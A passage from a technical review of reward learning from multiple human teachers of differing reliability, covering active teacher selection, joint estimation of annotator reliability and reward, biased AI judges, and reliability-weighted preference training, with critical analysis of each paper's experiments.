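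The algorithm that picked the teacher had access to every teacher's true β for every question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this isn't possible with real people, so their results show how much perfect knowledge of expertise could help. They also did not test whether the teacher with the highest β is the best one to ask.

### Why a teacher's mistakes can help

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that the most reliable teacher is often not the best one to ask. A less reliable teacher, with β = 1, picks the better option 62% of the time when it is worth 0.5 more and 95% of the time when it is worth 3 more, so the frequency of this teacher's mistakes indicates how much better the option is. A teacher with β = 50 is right nearly 100% of the time in both cases, which shows only which option is better. A robot needs to know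 the size of the difference to decide whether sparing the rug is worth a longer route.

Barnett and colleagues assume that the learner knows each teacher's β. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the learner has a belief about the weights, w. At each step, the learner:

1. draws two options at random;
2. works out, for each teacher, how likely each answer is and what the learner would believe after hearing it;
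3. scores each of those beliefs by its expected error, and averages the scores over the two answers;
4. asks the teacher with the lowest average, and updates its belief on the answer.

In symbols, the learner picks

β* = argmin E[M(P(w | answer), w)],

where the minimum is over the teachers' coefficients and the average is over the current belief about w and the teacher's possible answers. M is the error measure. Barnett and colleagues use either the squared distance from the true weights, averaged over the belief, or the log loss, which is smaller when the belief gives the true weights a higher probability. They reject a common alternative, which picks the question that eliminates the most of the current belief. A higher β eliminates more, but what remains isn't necessarily more accurate.

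The table applies the squared-error rule to two simple beliefs, each with two possibilities that start out equally likely. In the first, it is uncertain which option is better. In the second, the better option is known, but not how much better it is.

| Teacher's β | Expected error if the gap is +1 or −1 | Expected error if the gap is 0.5 or 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (or no question) | 2.00 | 3.13 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 2.62 |
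| 2 | 0.84 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 2.93 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 3.13 |

The most rational teacher is best when the direction of the gap is unknown, but is as useless as one who answers at random when only the size is unknown. Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern when the belief about the gap is a bell curve. A high β is best if the curve is wide or centred on zero, but a β of around 1 can be best if the curve is narrow and lies mostly on one side of zero.

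### How much one answer reveals

A formula from statistics shows which β is best for learning the size of a gap d. The Fisher information of an answer measures how sharply its probability depends on d. To compute it, take the derivative of the log-probability of each answer with respect to d, square it, and average over the two answers. Writing σ for σ(βd), the derivatives are β(1 − σ) for the better option and −βσ for the worse one, so the information is

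σ · β²(1 − σ)² + (1 − σ) · β²σ² = β²σ(1 − σ).

The factor β² grows with rationality, but σ(1 − σ) shrinks towards zero as mistakes become rare. For a given gap, setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

2 / (βd) = 2σ(βd) − 1,

which holds when βd is about 2.4. The most informative teacher therefore picks the better option about 92% of the time. The same number came up in calibration, where the gap is known and β isn't, because the two play symmetrical roles.

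| Gap | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.00 |

After n answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(nI), where I is the information per answer. If the gap is 3, a hundred answers from a teacher with β = 1 give a standard error of about 0.5. A hundred answers from a teacher with β = 4 give a standard error of about 10, which is too large for the estimate to be useful. If the gap is 0.5, however, the teacher with β = 4 is seven times as informative as the one with β = 1.

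Noisy teachers are useful here only because a comparison has two possible answers. A numerical answer shows the size directly. *A Robust UCB Scheme for Active Learning in Regression from Strategic Crowds* (2016) studies numerical labels and finds that the best annotator to ask is always the one whose errors vary least.

Barnett and colleagues' result also depends on the learner not choosing its questions. A learner that can choose them can ask a precise owner whether sparing the rug is worth a two-minute detour, then a four-minute one, and so narrow down how many minutes of detour sparing it is worth. The two options in such questions are nearly tied, and at a tie the information from an answer is β²/4, so the most rational teacher is again the best one to ask.

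### Twenty-one restaurant critics

Barnett and colleagues tested their rule in a simulation where the learner recommended restaurants. Each restaurant had cleanliness and spiciness scores from 1 to 10 and was either vegan-friendly or not. The three true weights lay between −10 and 10. The 21 teachers had β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. In each of 100 repeats, the learner asked 100 questions about randomly generated pairs.

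Choosing teachers by the rule gave lower error than always asking the most rational teacher, always asking the one with β = 1, or asking one at random. The rule selected highly rational teachers at first, to establish which restaurants were better, and less rational ones later, to establish how much better they were.

The scale of the rewards made this an especially good case for noisy teachers. With weights and features in these ranges, the rewards of two random restaurants typically differ by about 30. At that gap, even the teacher with β = 0.2, the second lowest of the 21, makes a mistake on only one question in 400, so nearly all the teachers were close to error-free on a typical question.

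The experiment also measured errors in the weights instead of the quality of the recommendations. Precise teachers can reveal the ranking of restaurants, so some of the rule's advantage may have come from learning the overall size of the weights, which does not affect the choice of the best restaurant.

The result requires the learner to know each teacher's β, because the answers alone reveal only the product of β and the gap. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the learner may not know these β values in practice.

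### When asking has a price

Barnett and colleagues plan only one question ahead and treat every question as free. Freedman and colleagues, in a paper first released in 2023 and revised in 2026, added a cost for each question and longer-term planning. They call their model the hidden utility bandit, after the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts.

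In a hidden utility bandit, each arm produces items at random from its own fixed mix. The agent doesn't know the mixes or how much each item is worth (its utility), but it does know each teacher's β and fee. On each turn it either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out and receives the item's utility, but doesn't see what that utility is. If it asks a teacher, it pays the fee and learns which of two random items the teacher prefers. The agent tries to collect as much total utility as possible, with later turns counting slightly less.

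The main example is a system that recommends AI conferences to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to the student, papers on benchmarks 5 and papers on theory 1. ICLR has 80% applications and 20% theory, so an average paper there is worth 6.6. ICML has 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applications were worth 6 instead of 8, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and ICML would be better. The student ranks the three paper types in the same order in both cases, so the system has to learn how much more the student values one type than another.

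The agent plans with the POMCPOW algorithm. Before each turn, it simulates many possible futures, each based on utilities and mixes drawn from its current belief. The simulations form a tree, and at the end of each branch the planner estimates the remaining reward by assuming that the agent keeps pulling the arm that looks best. The agent then takes the action that did best on average and updates its belief. Given enough simulations, its choice approaches the best possible one for its current belief, weighing what it would learn from an answer against the turn and the fee spent on asking. When Freedman and colleagues raised the fees, the agent asked less often, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

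They tested it on 20 recommendation tasks, with 25 runs of 1,000 turns each. It earned more discounted reward and learned the utilities more accurately than simpler agents, which spent the first 50, 100 or 200 turns choosing randomly between pulling arms and asking a teacher, then settled on whichever conference looked best. The comparison is weak because the simpler agents could ask only a professor with β = 0.01, who is right 52.5% of the time even when two items differ by 10 in utility.

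A fairer test compared the full method with a version that could decide when to ask but got a random professor each time. The full method earned more throughout, while the restricted version chose all three conferences about equally often. Knowing whom to ask therefore helped, but the choice was easy because the three professors had coefficients of 0, 0.01 and 50, and only the last was useful for learning which items were better.

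Freedman and colleagues are technically correct that mistakes can sometimes make the professor with β = 0.01 more informative than the one with β = 50, but the difference is far too small to matter here. The agent has 1,000 turns, and it would need about 40,000 answers from the professor with β = 0.01 to estimate a gap of 3 with a standard error of 1. It would need about 20 from a teacher with β = 0.8. The experiment therefore supports avoiding unreliable teachers more than it supports learning from their mistakes.

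### Estimating β by asking everyone the same question

Freedman and colleagues also give a way to estimate β from preference data. All the teachers repeatedly compare the same two items, where one is known to be better. If a teacher picks the worse item with probability P, then

β̂ = ln(1/P − 1),

which equals the teacher's true β times the gap between the items. Since the gap is the same for everyone, the ratios between the teachers' coefficients are right even if nobody knows the gap. If the learner does know it, dividing by the gap gives the true coefficients.

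In 100 simulations, an agent learned from two teachers whose true β values were 0.01 and 1. It acted at random for 1,000 turns, estimated both values and rescaled them so that the larger was 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, which Freedman and colleagues consider accurate. This corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, small enough to tell the two teachers apart. But an agent that estimated the near-random teacher's β at 0.25 would give that teacher's answers 25 times too much weight.

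They then applied the method to a simulated trial of COVID-19 vaccines. The arms are two vaccines and no vaccine, the items are patients' symptoms, and the "teachers" are a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test. The fees are based on real prices of $1.20, $42 and $62, respectively. To set the coefficients, they took each test's sensitivity (the share of infected people it detects) as the probability that it ranks a healthy patient above an infected one. This gave coefficients of 0.36 for the survey, 1.32 for the antigen test and 2.54 for the PCR test.

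These coefficients correspond to plausible sensitivities of 59%, 79% and 93% if the utilities of healthy and infected patients differ by 1. But in the trial, having no symptoms is worth 8 and having a fever is worth 0.5. With that difference of 7.5, the survey would be right 94% of the time and the PCR test almost always. Unless the simulation rescales the utilities, its tests are far more accurate than real ones.

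The planning agent found the best vaccine with few tests, while the simpler agents needed many more. Giving out vaccines at random, without testing, earned slightly more reward than the planning agent but never identified the best vaccine. Freedman and colleagues suggest that this policy did well because it avoided testing costs. But the fees were at most 0.31 per test, whereas a random vaccination earned about 6 on average, so testing probably reduced reward mainly by using up turns.

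### Choosing the question and the person together

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose the question and the teacher together, and give each teacher a separate β for each subject. They say earlier work on choosing teachers assumed that each teacher's β was the same across subjects. This is true of the papers by Barnett and Freedman, but Daniels-Koch and Freedman had already let β vary with the question.

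The reward is again a weighted sum of features, with weights θ. If z is the difference between two answers' features, a teacher's response adds

β² · σ(βθ·z) · (1 − σ(βθ·z)) · zzᵀ

to a matrix that records how much the learner knows about each combination of weights. At each step, the algorithm estimates θ and picks the question and teacher that would most increase the determinant of this matrix. Statisticians call this a D-optimal design. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights, so the learner avoids leaving any combination of weights poorly known.

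For any one question, the teacher affects this choice only through β²σ(1 − σ), the same expression as before. Liu and colleagues prove that the most rational teacher isn't always the most informative, and conclude that people from other fields could offer valuable insights on legal questions. But the theorem is only about the statistics of mistakes, so it would apply equally to a lawyer who made more mistakes because they were tired.

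In the simulations, each of 20 teachers had a coefficient for each of five subjects, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 2. The learner could ask 1,000 questions from a pool of 10,000.

| What the learner chose | Generalised variance (both chosen = 1) | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Question and teacher | 1 | 1.25 |
| Question only | 7 | 1.48 |
| Teacher only | 460 | 2.16 |
| Neither | 34,000 | 3.30 |

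Choosing the question helped more than choosing the teacher, though choosing both worked best. The errors are useful mainly for ranking the methods, because a learner that guessed zero for every weight would have an error of 1.12 by the paper's definition, lower than all four methods.

Liu and colleagues didn't compare their method with always asking the most rational teacher. In this simulation the two policies would rarely choose different teachers, because the rewards of the two options typically differ by about 0.25, and a β below 2 is the most informative only when the gap is more than 1.2. The theorem may therefore have had little effect on the results.

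They also tested the method using 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a set of people's ratings of chatbot replies. This time they had to estimate the coefficients. They divided the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, then estimated the reward and a β for each group on each topic from preference data. To fix the scale, they set every group's β to 1 on one topic. Fixing one coefficient would have been enough. Fixing 14 also assumes that all the groups are equally reliable on that topic, which would distort the estimated reward if it is wrong.

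With the estimated coefficients held fixed, the algorithm chose 5,000 comparisons and learned a reward from them. Liu and colleagues then used this reward to pick the best of two to four replies to each question, and looked up the score that people had given that reply. When the algorithm selected 50 comparisons at a time, the average score was 69.7 when it chose both questions and groups, 69.3 when it chose only groups, 68.4 when it chose only questions, and 68.7 when both were picked at random. The gain of about one point over random choice is statistically significant but small, and it fell to half a point when the algorithm selected 100 comparisons at a time. Unlike in the simulations, choosing the teacher (here, a group) helped more than choosing the question.

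The people in PRISM may want different things, so it isn't an ideal test of choosing whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the field, notes that PRISM's 1,500 participants come from 75 countries and that its purpose is to study how preferences vary. A model with one shared reward treats a group with unusual preferences as unreliable, so the algorithm may give its members a low β and ask them less often. Freedman and colleagues warn that biased estimates of rationality could exclude some groups' perspectives in this way.

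It is also unclear how well the method tolerates wrong coefficients. When Liu and colleagues added random amounts of up to 3 to the true coefficients during selection, performance stayed stable. But they tested only coefficients that were too high, and used them only to choose questions and teachers. Wrong coefficients can also do harm when the learner uses them to interpret the answers, as in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues.

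### When the learner doesn't know who is reliable

Researchers who collect labels have been choosing among labellers of unknown reliability for longer than researchers who learn rewards. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) describes a 2013 method that estimates each labeller's expertise while training a classifier, and uses those estimates to choose the next item and who should label it. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) describes a method that starts without outside information about the experts and collects more opinions on the cases whose labels are least certain.

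When reliability is uncertain, asking several people may work better than choosing the single best one. In tests on text labels from real crowdworkers, *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026) found that methods which asked several people about the same item tended to beat methods that relied on the best annotator's answer. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that, with a limited number of known answers, calibrating a whole panel of AI judges usually worked better than keeping only the most accurate ones. Neither result is about learning a reward, but both suggest that a learner can lose useful evidence by asking only the people who look most reliable.

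In reward learning, Shejole and colleagues estimate each worker's β from the same comparisons as the reward, but they don't choose whom to ask. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, do choose what to ask, and they estimate the source's errors along with the reward. Their source is an AI judge, whose errors they treat as systematic bias instead of a low β. If people prefer reply A with probability σ(x·θ), the judge prefers it with probability

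σ(x·θ + w·a).

Here x is the difference between the replies' reward features, w is the difference in features that might sway the judge, such as length, and a measures how strongly those features sway the judge. A limited number of trusted human answers helps separate θ from a.

Some comparisons that look informative about the reward then turn out to say little, because the judge's answer could equally reflect its bias. With one reward feature and one bias feature, the information left about the reward is

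Σtx² − (Σtxw)² / Σtw²,

where t is the judge's probability of choosing A times its probability of choosing B. Suppose the judge compares ten pairs of replies. In each pair, the replies differ by one unit in helpfulness and one unit in length, and t is the same throughout. If the more helpful reply is always the longer one, nothing is left, because the judge could be rewarding either quality. If it is longer in eight pairs and shorter in two, 64% of the information remains. With five of each, all of it remains.

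Another reason not to rely on calibration alone is that a judge's biases may cancel out on the calibration questions but stop cancelling once the learner starts picking the questions it rates most informative. Du and colleagues therefore choose comparisons by how much information remains after allowing for bias, and give priority to the parts of the reward that most affect the system's behaviour.

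They tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's votes between chatbot replies, with 17 AI judges and 15 budgets. On average, a proxy for regret was 29.1% lower than with an otherwise identical method that ignored the bias when choosing comparisons. The advantage tended to be larger when the judge's bias was harder to separate from the reward. But the method has to learn from earlier human and AI answers which features sway the judge, and Du and colleagues show that mistakes at this stage can make it worse than the simpler method.

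## Learning reliability and reward together without known answers, 2025 and 2026

Du and colleagues needed some trusted human answers to separate a judge's bias from the reward, but often none are available. Shejole and colleagues point out that questions with known answers are costly and sometimes don't exist, and no answer key could settle which of two poems is better. Questions that do have known answers may be too easy to reveal much about a worker's reliability. The organisers of FaceAge, a data set in which workers judge which of two photographed people is older, screened workers with pairs whose ages were far apart. This catches people who click at random but doesn't show how well the others judge pairs close in age.

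Joint estimation uses agreement between sources instead. Suppose three annotators answer many questions with two options each, err independently, and are equally accurate whichever option is right. For an annotator with accuracy p, let c = 2p − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. The share of questions on which two annotators agree, minus the share on which they disagree, equals the product of their c values. If A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so

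c_A² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64.

Taking c_A = 0.8 gives accuracies of 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C. At a reward gap of 1, these correspond to β values of 2.2, 1.4 and 0.8. The calculation requires no known answers, but it does require at least three annotators, because the agreement between two gives only one product for two unknowns.

### What agreement cannot reveal

−0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. The three annotators would agree exactly as often if their accuracies were 10%, 20% and 30% and every correct answer were the opposite of what it seems. In the Boltzmann model, flipping the sign of every reward and every β likewise leaves each product β(r_A − r_B) unchanged.

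In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove that this flip, rescaling and adding a constant are the only ambiguities if the items differ in reward and every source compares every pair. They exclude the flipped version by requiring every coefficient to be positive. Shejole and colleagues allow negative coefficients but start every worker at 0.8, so the first estimate follows the majority. Both methods assume that the sources, taken together, do better than chance. A trusted answer about one pair would also settle the sign.

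Shared errors are harder to deal with. Suppose A, B and C all judge by what looks best, but what looks best is worse in a fifth of the questions. Their agreement rates can still be 74%, 66% and 62%, so the learner still estimates A's accuracy at 90%, when it is really 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. Adding annotators who share the same error would only make the learner more certain of the wrong figure. In the Boltzmann model, if everyone adds the same bias b to an item's reward r, their answers depend only on r + b, and the learner mistakes that sum for the reward.

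If the sources share the bias to different degrees, a single reward no longer explains all their answers, and a learner with enough data can detect the poor fit. But it still can't identify which of the two patterns in the answers is the reward and which is the bias.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) gave a general version of this argument in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward. If a homeowner always walks over the rug, at least three explanations fit perfectly:

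- The owner wants to walk over the rug and plans perfectly.
- The owner wants to protect the rug and always does the opposite of what would protect it.
- The owner has no preference, and walking over the rug is a habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that extreme explanations like these are about as short as any that fit the behaviour. They argue that the true explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe someone's real wishes and real biases separately. The learner therefore can't rely on simplicity to find the true explanation. It needs assumptions about how people err, which it can't get from observation.

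Joint estimation avoids the argument by making strong assumptions about the planner. It assumes that each source has one β for all questions and that all sources follow the same reward. Under these assumptions, a person without preferences would answer at random, so the third explanation no longer fits an owner who always walks over the rug. Assuming that sources mostly beat chance rules out the second. The first explanation remains, and it causes errors when everybody makes the same mistake, because the model treats any consistent shared behaviour as what people want.

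### BoRaEM, step by step

In August 2026, Shejole and colleagues published BoRaEM, an algorithm for joint estimation. It uses the heterogeneous Bradley–Terry model from 2020, with each worker's β_s between −1 (someone who answers backwards) and 1. That model's log-likelihood isn't concave, so BoRaEM uses Pólya–Gamma augmentation, which in effect replaces each answer's log-likelihood with a parabola that touches the true curve at the current estimate and never rises above it. Any step that raises the sum of the parabolas also raises the true likelihood, and the peak of a parabola has a simple formula.

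The algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Set every β to 0.8 and every reward to zero.
2. For each comparison i, let d_i be the winner's current reward minus the loser's, and let η_i = β_s · d_i. Compute κ_i = tanh(η_i / 2) / (2η_i), which sets how sharply the parabola curves. It is 1/4 when η_i is zero and shrinks as η_i moves away from zero.
3. Hold the coefficients fixed and update the rewards. An item's new reward is a weighted average over its comparisons. Each win contributes the opponent's reward plus 1 / (2β_sκ_i), each loss contributes the opponent's reward minus that amount, and the weights are β_s²κ_i. Solving a set of linear equations gives all the rewards at once.
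4. Hold the rewards fixed and update each worker's coefficient to β_s = Σ d_i / (2 Σ κ_i d_i²), summing over that worker's comparisons.
5. Alternate between steps 3 and 4 a few times, centre and rescale the rewards, adjust the coefficients to compensate, and return to step 2 until the likelihood stops improving.

The published pseudocode updates the coefficients before the rewards. But if all rewards are zero, that order would set every coefficient to zero and leave the algorithm stuck, so the rewards have to be updated first.

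Suppose a worker has answered 20 questions, each with a gap of 1 under the current rewards, and 16 of the answers agree with those rewards. If the rewards stay fixed, successive updates move the worker's β from 0.8 to 1.26, 1.36 and 1.38, and it settles at log(16/4), or 1.39, the value calibration would give if the current rewards were known to be true. The default prior on β lowers this to 1.08. Both values exceed 1 because the update formula doesn't enforce the model's limits. A worker who agrees on only 4 of the 20 questions gets a β of −1.39 without the prior, and BoRaEM then counts this worker's votes in reverse.

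Shejole and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem, but their experiments are far from meeting its conditions. The theorem requires rewards within 0.1 of zero, so even the best worker it allows is right at most 55% of the time. The experiments scale rewards to a typical size of 1. The theorem also requires the number of comparisons to be at least several times the product of the number of workers and the number of items. For FaceAge that product is 37 million, but the data set has 250,249 comparisons.

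The proof also assumes that no worker's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. Workers who make as many random comparisons as the theorem requires would almost certainly create loops, so both conditions can hardly hold at once. Even if they do, the theorem only shows that each round of steps 3 and 4 ends near the best solution for that round's parabolas. The whole algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a point where the likelihood stops improving, which could be a local maximum rather than the highest one.

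### Two data sets and many spammers

FaceAge contains photographs of 9,150 people, judged by 4,091 workers. The real ages of the people photographed are the answer key. In the second data set, Passage, 624 workers made 11,763 comparisons, each time judging which of two texts is harder to read. Standard reading levels are the answer key. Accuracy is the share of item pairs that a method puts in the right order.

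| Method | FaceAge | Passage | Seconds to run on FaceAge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry, every worker equal | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 |
| Crowd-BT (2013) | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 |
| Heterogeneous Bradley–Terry (2020) | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 |
| BoRaEM (2026) | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 |

On FaceAge, estimating 4,091 coefficients orders one more pair in every 500 correctly. The organisers had already removed the workers who failed the easy test questions, so the coefficients had less to correct. The gain is probably also small because workers share some errors, which no choice of coefficients can correct. For example, some people look younger than they are, and even careful workers misjudge them in the same way as everyone else.

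The gains on Passage are larger, and Crowd-BT does best there. Crowd-BT assumes that people make some errors even on easy questions, which may suit Passage, whose organisers report no screening. BoRaEM's clearest advantage over the 2020 method, which uses the same model, is speed. It runs about 13 times as fast on FaceAge.

To test robustness, Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to FaceAge until they made up 44.4% of all workers. Each spammer gave about as many answers as an original worker. The spammers answered at random in one test, always favoured one side of the screen in another, and deliberately gave wrong answers in a third. A fourth test mixed all three kinds. BoRaEM and the two methods from 2020 were the most robust in all four tests, followed by Crowd-BT and Factor-BT, while plain Bradley–Terry lost a lot of accuracy.

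Equal weights do badly when some workers deliberately lie. If 44.4% of workers give the opposite of the honest answer, they cancel most of the honest signal, leaving a ninth of what there would be if everyone were honest. A method that allows negative coefficients can recover the rest by reversing the liars' votes, but only while honest workers outnumber liars. The tests kept the share of liars below 50%. If liars had been the majority, a learner that starts by following the majority would probably have reversed the ranking and given the honest workers negative coefficients.

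The same problem affects how to read the main simulations, in which the workers' coefficients are spread evenly between −1 and 1. About half the workers then tend to answer backwards, and nothing in the answers shows which half. BoRaEM still ranked the items well, so either the honest workers must have outweighed the others by chance, or someone must have corrected the direction of the ranking before scoring it. Shejole and colleagues also report that on FaceAge, BoRaEM performs equally well whether every coefficient starts at a negative value or at the matching positive one. These two starts lead to equally likely solutions with opposite rankings, so equal accuracy again requires a correction.

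### When estimating skill hurts

Estimating reliability can lower accuracy when nobody answers backwards and each worker gives only a few answers, as in the simulations by Shejole and colleagues. If the workers' true reliability coefficients β are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of 0.5 is off by about 0.29 for a typical worker. With a typical reward gap of 1.4 and a β of 0.5, an estimate from n answers has a standard error of about 1.5/√n, even if the rewards are already known. By this rough calculation, the individual estimate is more accurate than the average only after about 27 answers. If the coefficients range from −1 to 1, the average is off by about 0.58, and seven answers are enough.

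Estimating reliability therefore becomes worthwhile with far fewer answers per worker when some workers answer backwards. These workers also make plain Bradley–Terry a weak baseline, because equal weighting cancels nearly all the signal when the average coefficient is zero. On Passage, which has only 19 answers per worker, estimation still gained 1.5 points, perhaps because real workers differ more from one another than the simulated workers did without adversaries.

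### Predicting β from who the annotator is

When people have given few answers, a learner can estimate their reliability partly from others who resemble them. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, predict β from what the learner knows about an annotator, such as age, education or familiarity with language models. Liu and Sun had also worked on the 2024 method for choosing questions and teachers together. Their new model is

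β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ₁ψ₁(x) + γ₂ψ₂(x) + …

Here x is the annotator's profile, each ψ is a known feature of it, and the learner estimates the weights γ from the comparisons. The weight on ψ₀ stays at 1, which fixes both the scale and the sign, but this requires assuming that a higher ψ₀ goes with better judgement.

The algorithm alternates between making small updates to the reward and to the γ weights. Each is easy to estimate when the other is fixed, but the errors are guaranteed to shrink only if the algorithm starts close enough to the true values.

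The method also gives a confidence interval for the reward. Such an interval has to be wider when β is unknown, because some of what the answers seem to reveal about the reward could be an effect of β instead. The formula is

information about the reward = I_rr − I_rβ · I_ββ⁻¹ · I_βr.

The first term is the information the learner would have if it knew every β. The second removes the part that could also be explained by a change in β, much as Du and colleagues removed what could be explained by an AI judge's bias.

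Suppose one group has a known β of 1 and another group's β is unknown. If every question has the same reward gap, the second group's answers add nothing to what the learner knows about that gap, however many there are, because some value of β fits them whatever the size of the gap. If the gaps vary, the second group's answers help show how large the gaps are relative to each other.

In simulations with five unknown weights, intervals meant to contain the true reward 95% of the time did so about 92% of the time with 400 comparisons and 95% with 600. Liu and colleagues then applied the method to the 42,306 PRISM comparisons that the 2024 method had used, where the reward alone had 2,048 weights. The table shows some of the estimated effects on β, each relative to a baseline group.

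| Annotator | Change in β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35–44 | +0.188 | 0.183 to 0.192 |
| Aged 55–64 | +0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | +0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Fluent in English | +0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure whether they have used a language model directly | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

These intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if all the comparisons were independent, when 1,500 people supplied about 28 each. If one 40-year-old is unusually careful, all of that person's answers count as separate evidence about people in their late thirties and early forties.

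The intervals also look too narrow under the model's own assumptions. A comparison with a reward gap of g adds at most g²/4 to the precision of such an effect. Even if every comparison in PRISM came from people aged 35 to 44, typical gaps would have to be about 4 to produce an interval as narrow as the first one in the table. The paper's two example pairs of replies, which come from another set of prompts, have estimated gaps of 0.02 and 1.5.

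A higher β may not mean better judgement either, because PRISM's annotators may want different things. Older annotators may simply agree more with the pooled reward.

The reward intervals have the opposite problem and can be too wide. When Liu and colleagues compare two replies, they add the uncertainties of the two rewards as if they were independent, reasoning that different language models wrote the replies. But both rewards are estimated from the same learned weights, so if the replies have similar features, most of the error cancels in the difference. The interval for the pair whose rewards differ by 0.02 runs from −1.14 to 1.18. Liu and colleagues compared two chatbots, Zephyr and Dolly, on their replies to 805 prompts, and counted a pair as a tie unless its interval excluded zero. Zephyr's win rate was 50.4%, which means it had only six more wins than losses.

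They also used the intervals to choose replies. A language model wrote up to 128 candidates for each prompt, and the system picked the one with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimated reward. This guards against replies whose estimated reward is high only because it is uncertain. A separate reward model, used for evaluation, scored these picks 0.7% to 2.2% higher than picks made by estimated reward. Selecting by the lower bound won 17 of 20 comparisons across four variants of the selection rule and five numbers of candidates.

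The gain may have little to do with β, though, because a lower bound can also be computed with one constant β for everybody. The paper reports no comparison with such a bound on the real data. A bound on a single reply's reward also needs care because pairwise answers identify only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out.

### Error tables for training language models

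*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, July 2026) again uses Dawid and Skene's error tables. Each annotator's three-by-three table gives the probability that they answer "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true preference. The EM algorithm estimates the tables and the true preferences together. The method then labels each pair of replies with its most probable preference and discards the pairs labelled as ties.

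The remaining pairs then train a language model through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. Each pair counts according to how far reliable annotators agree on it:

1. Give each annotator a reliability score q, the average of the three diagonal entries in the error table, which are the chances of a correct answer.
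2. Leave out tie votes and add up the q scores behind each reply to get its share of the weighted vote, P.
3. Compute s = 1 − H, where H is the entropy −Σ P log₂ P. This is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 for an even split.
4. Multiply the pair's training loss by ½(tanh(s) + 1).

With five equally reliable annotators, a pair they all agree on gets a weight of 0.88, and a pair they split three to two gets 0.51, more than half as much. The q scores also don't exclude spammers from this step, since someone who picks among the three answers at random has a q of 1/3, about half the average in the paper's larger pool of annotators. The error tables handle such a person better, because random answers don't affect which preference is most probable.

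Huang and colleagues tested the method on two data sets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, and HelpSteer2 has 11,824. They trained two language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The baseline runs gave every annotator equal weight. The table shows selected results without and with the reliability method, measured as the percentage of replies that an AI judge preferred to those of an older GPT-4 model.

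| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no preference training | 31.6 | 30.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama, DPO on MultiPref | 39.5 → 40.7 | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 |
| Qwen, DPO on MultiPref | 49.7 → 51.2 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| Qwen, SimPO on MultiPref | 69.1 → 85.4 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| Llama, SimPO on HelpSteer2 | 12.3 → 25.6 | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 |

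Scores rose in 32 of 36 comparisons, 15 of them significantly, and fell slightly in the other four. The largest gains were with SimPO, which had performed very badly on HelpSteer2. The improved Llama model still did worse on two of the three measures than it had before any preference training.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the error tables. Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref scored 46.6 on Arena-Hard with the full method, 45.4 without the agreement weights, and 42.5 without the error tables, which is lower than the 43.7 for ordinary DPO.

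Using the error tables also leaves less training data, because it classes 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal voting. Part of the gain may therefore come from dropping doubtful pairs. Huang and colleagues tested this by training on pairs that annotators said they were more confident about. This brought Arena-Hard to 45.2, about halfway to the full method's score. A closer test would drop the same number of pairs as the full method, choosing those with the narrowest majorities, to measure what information about individual annotators adds.

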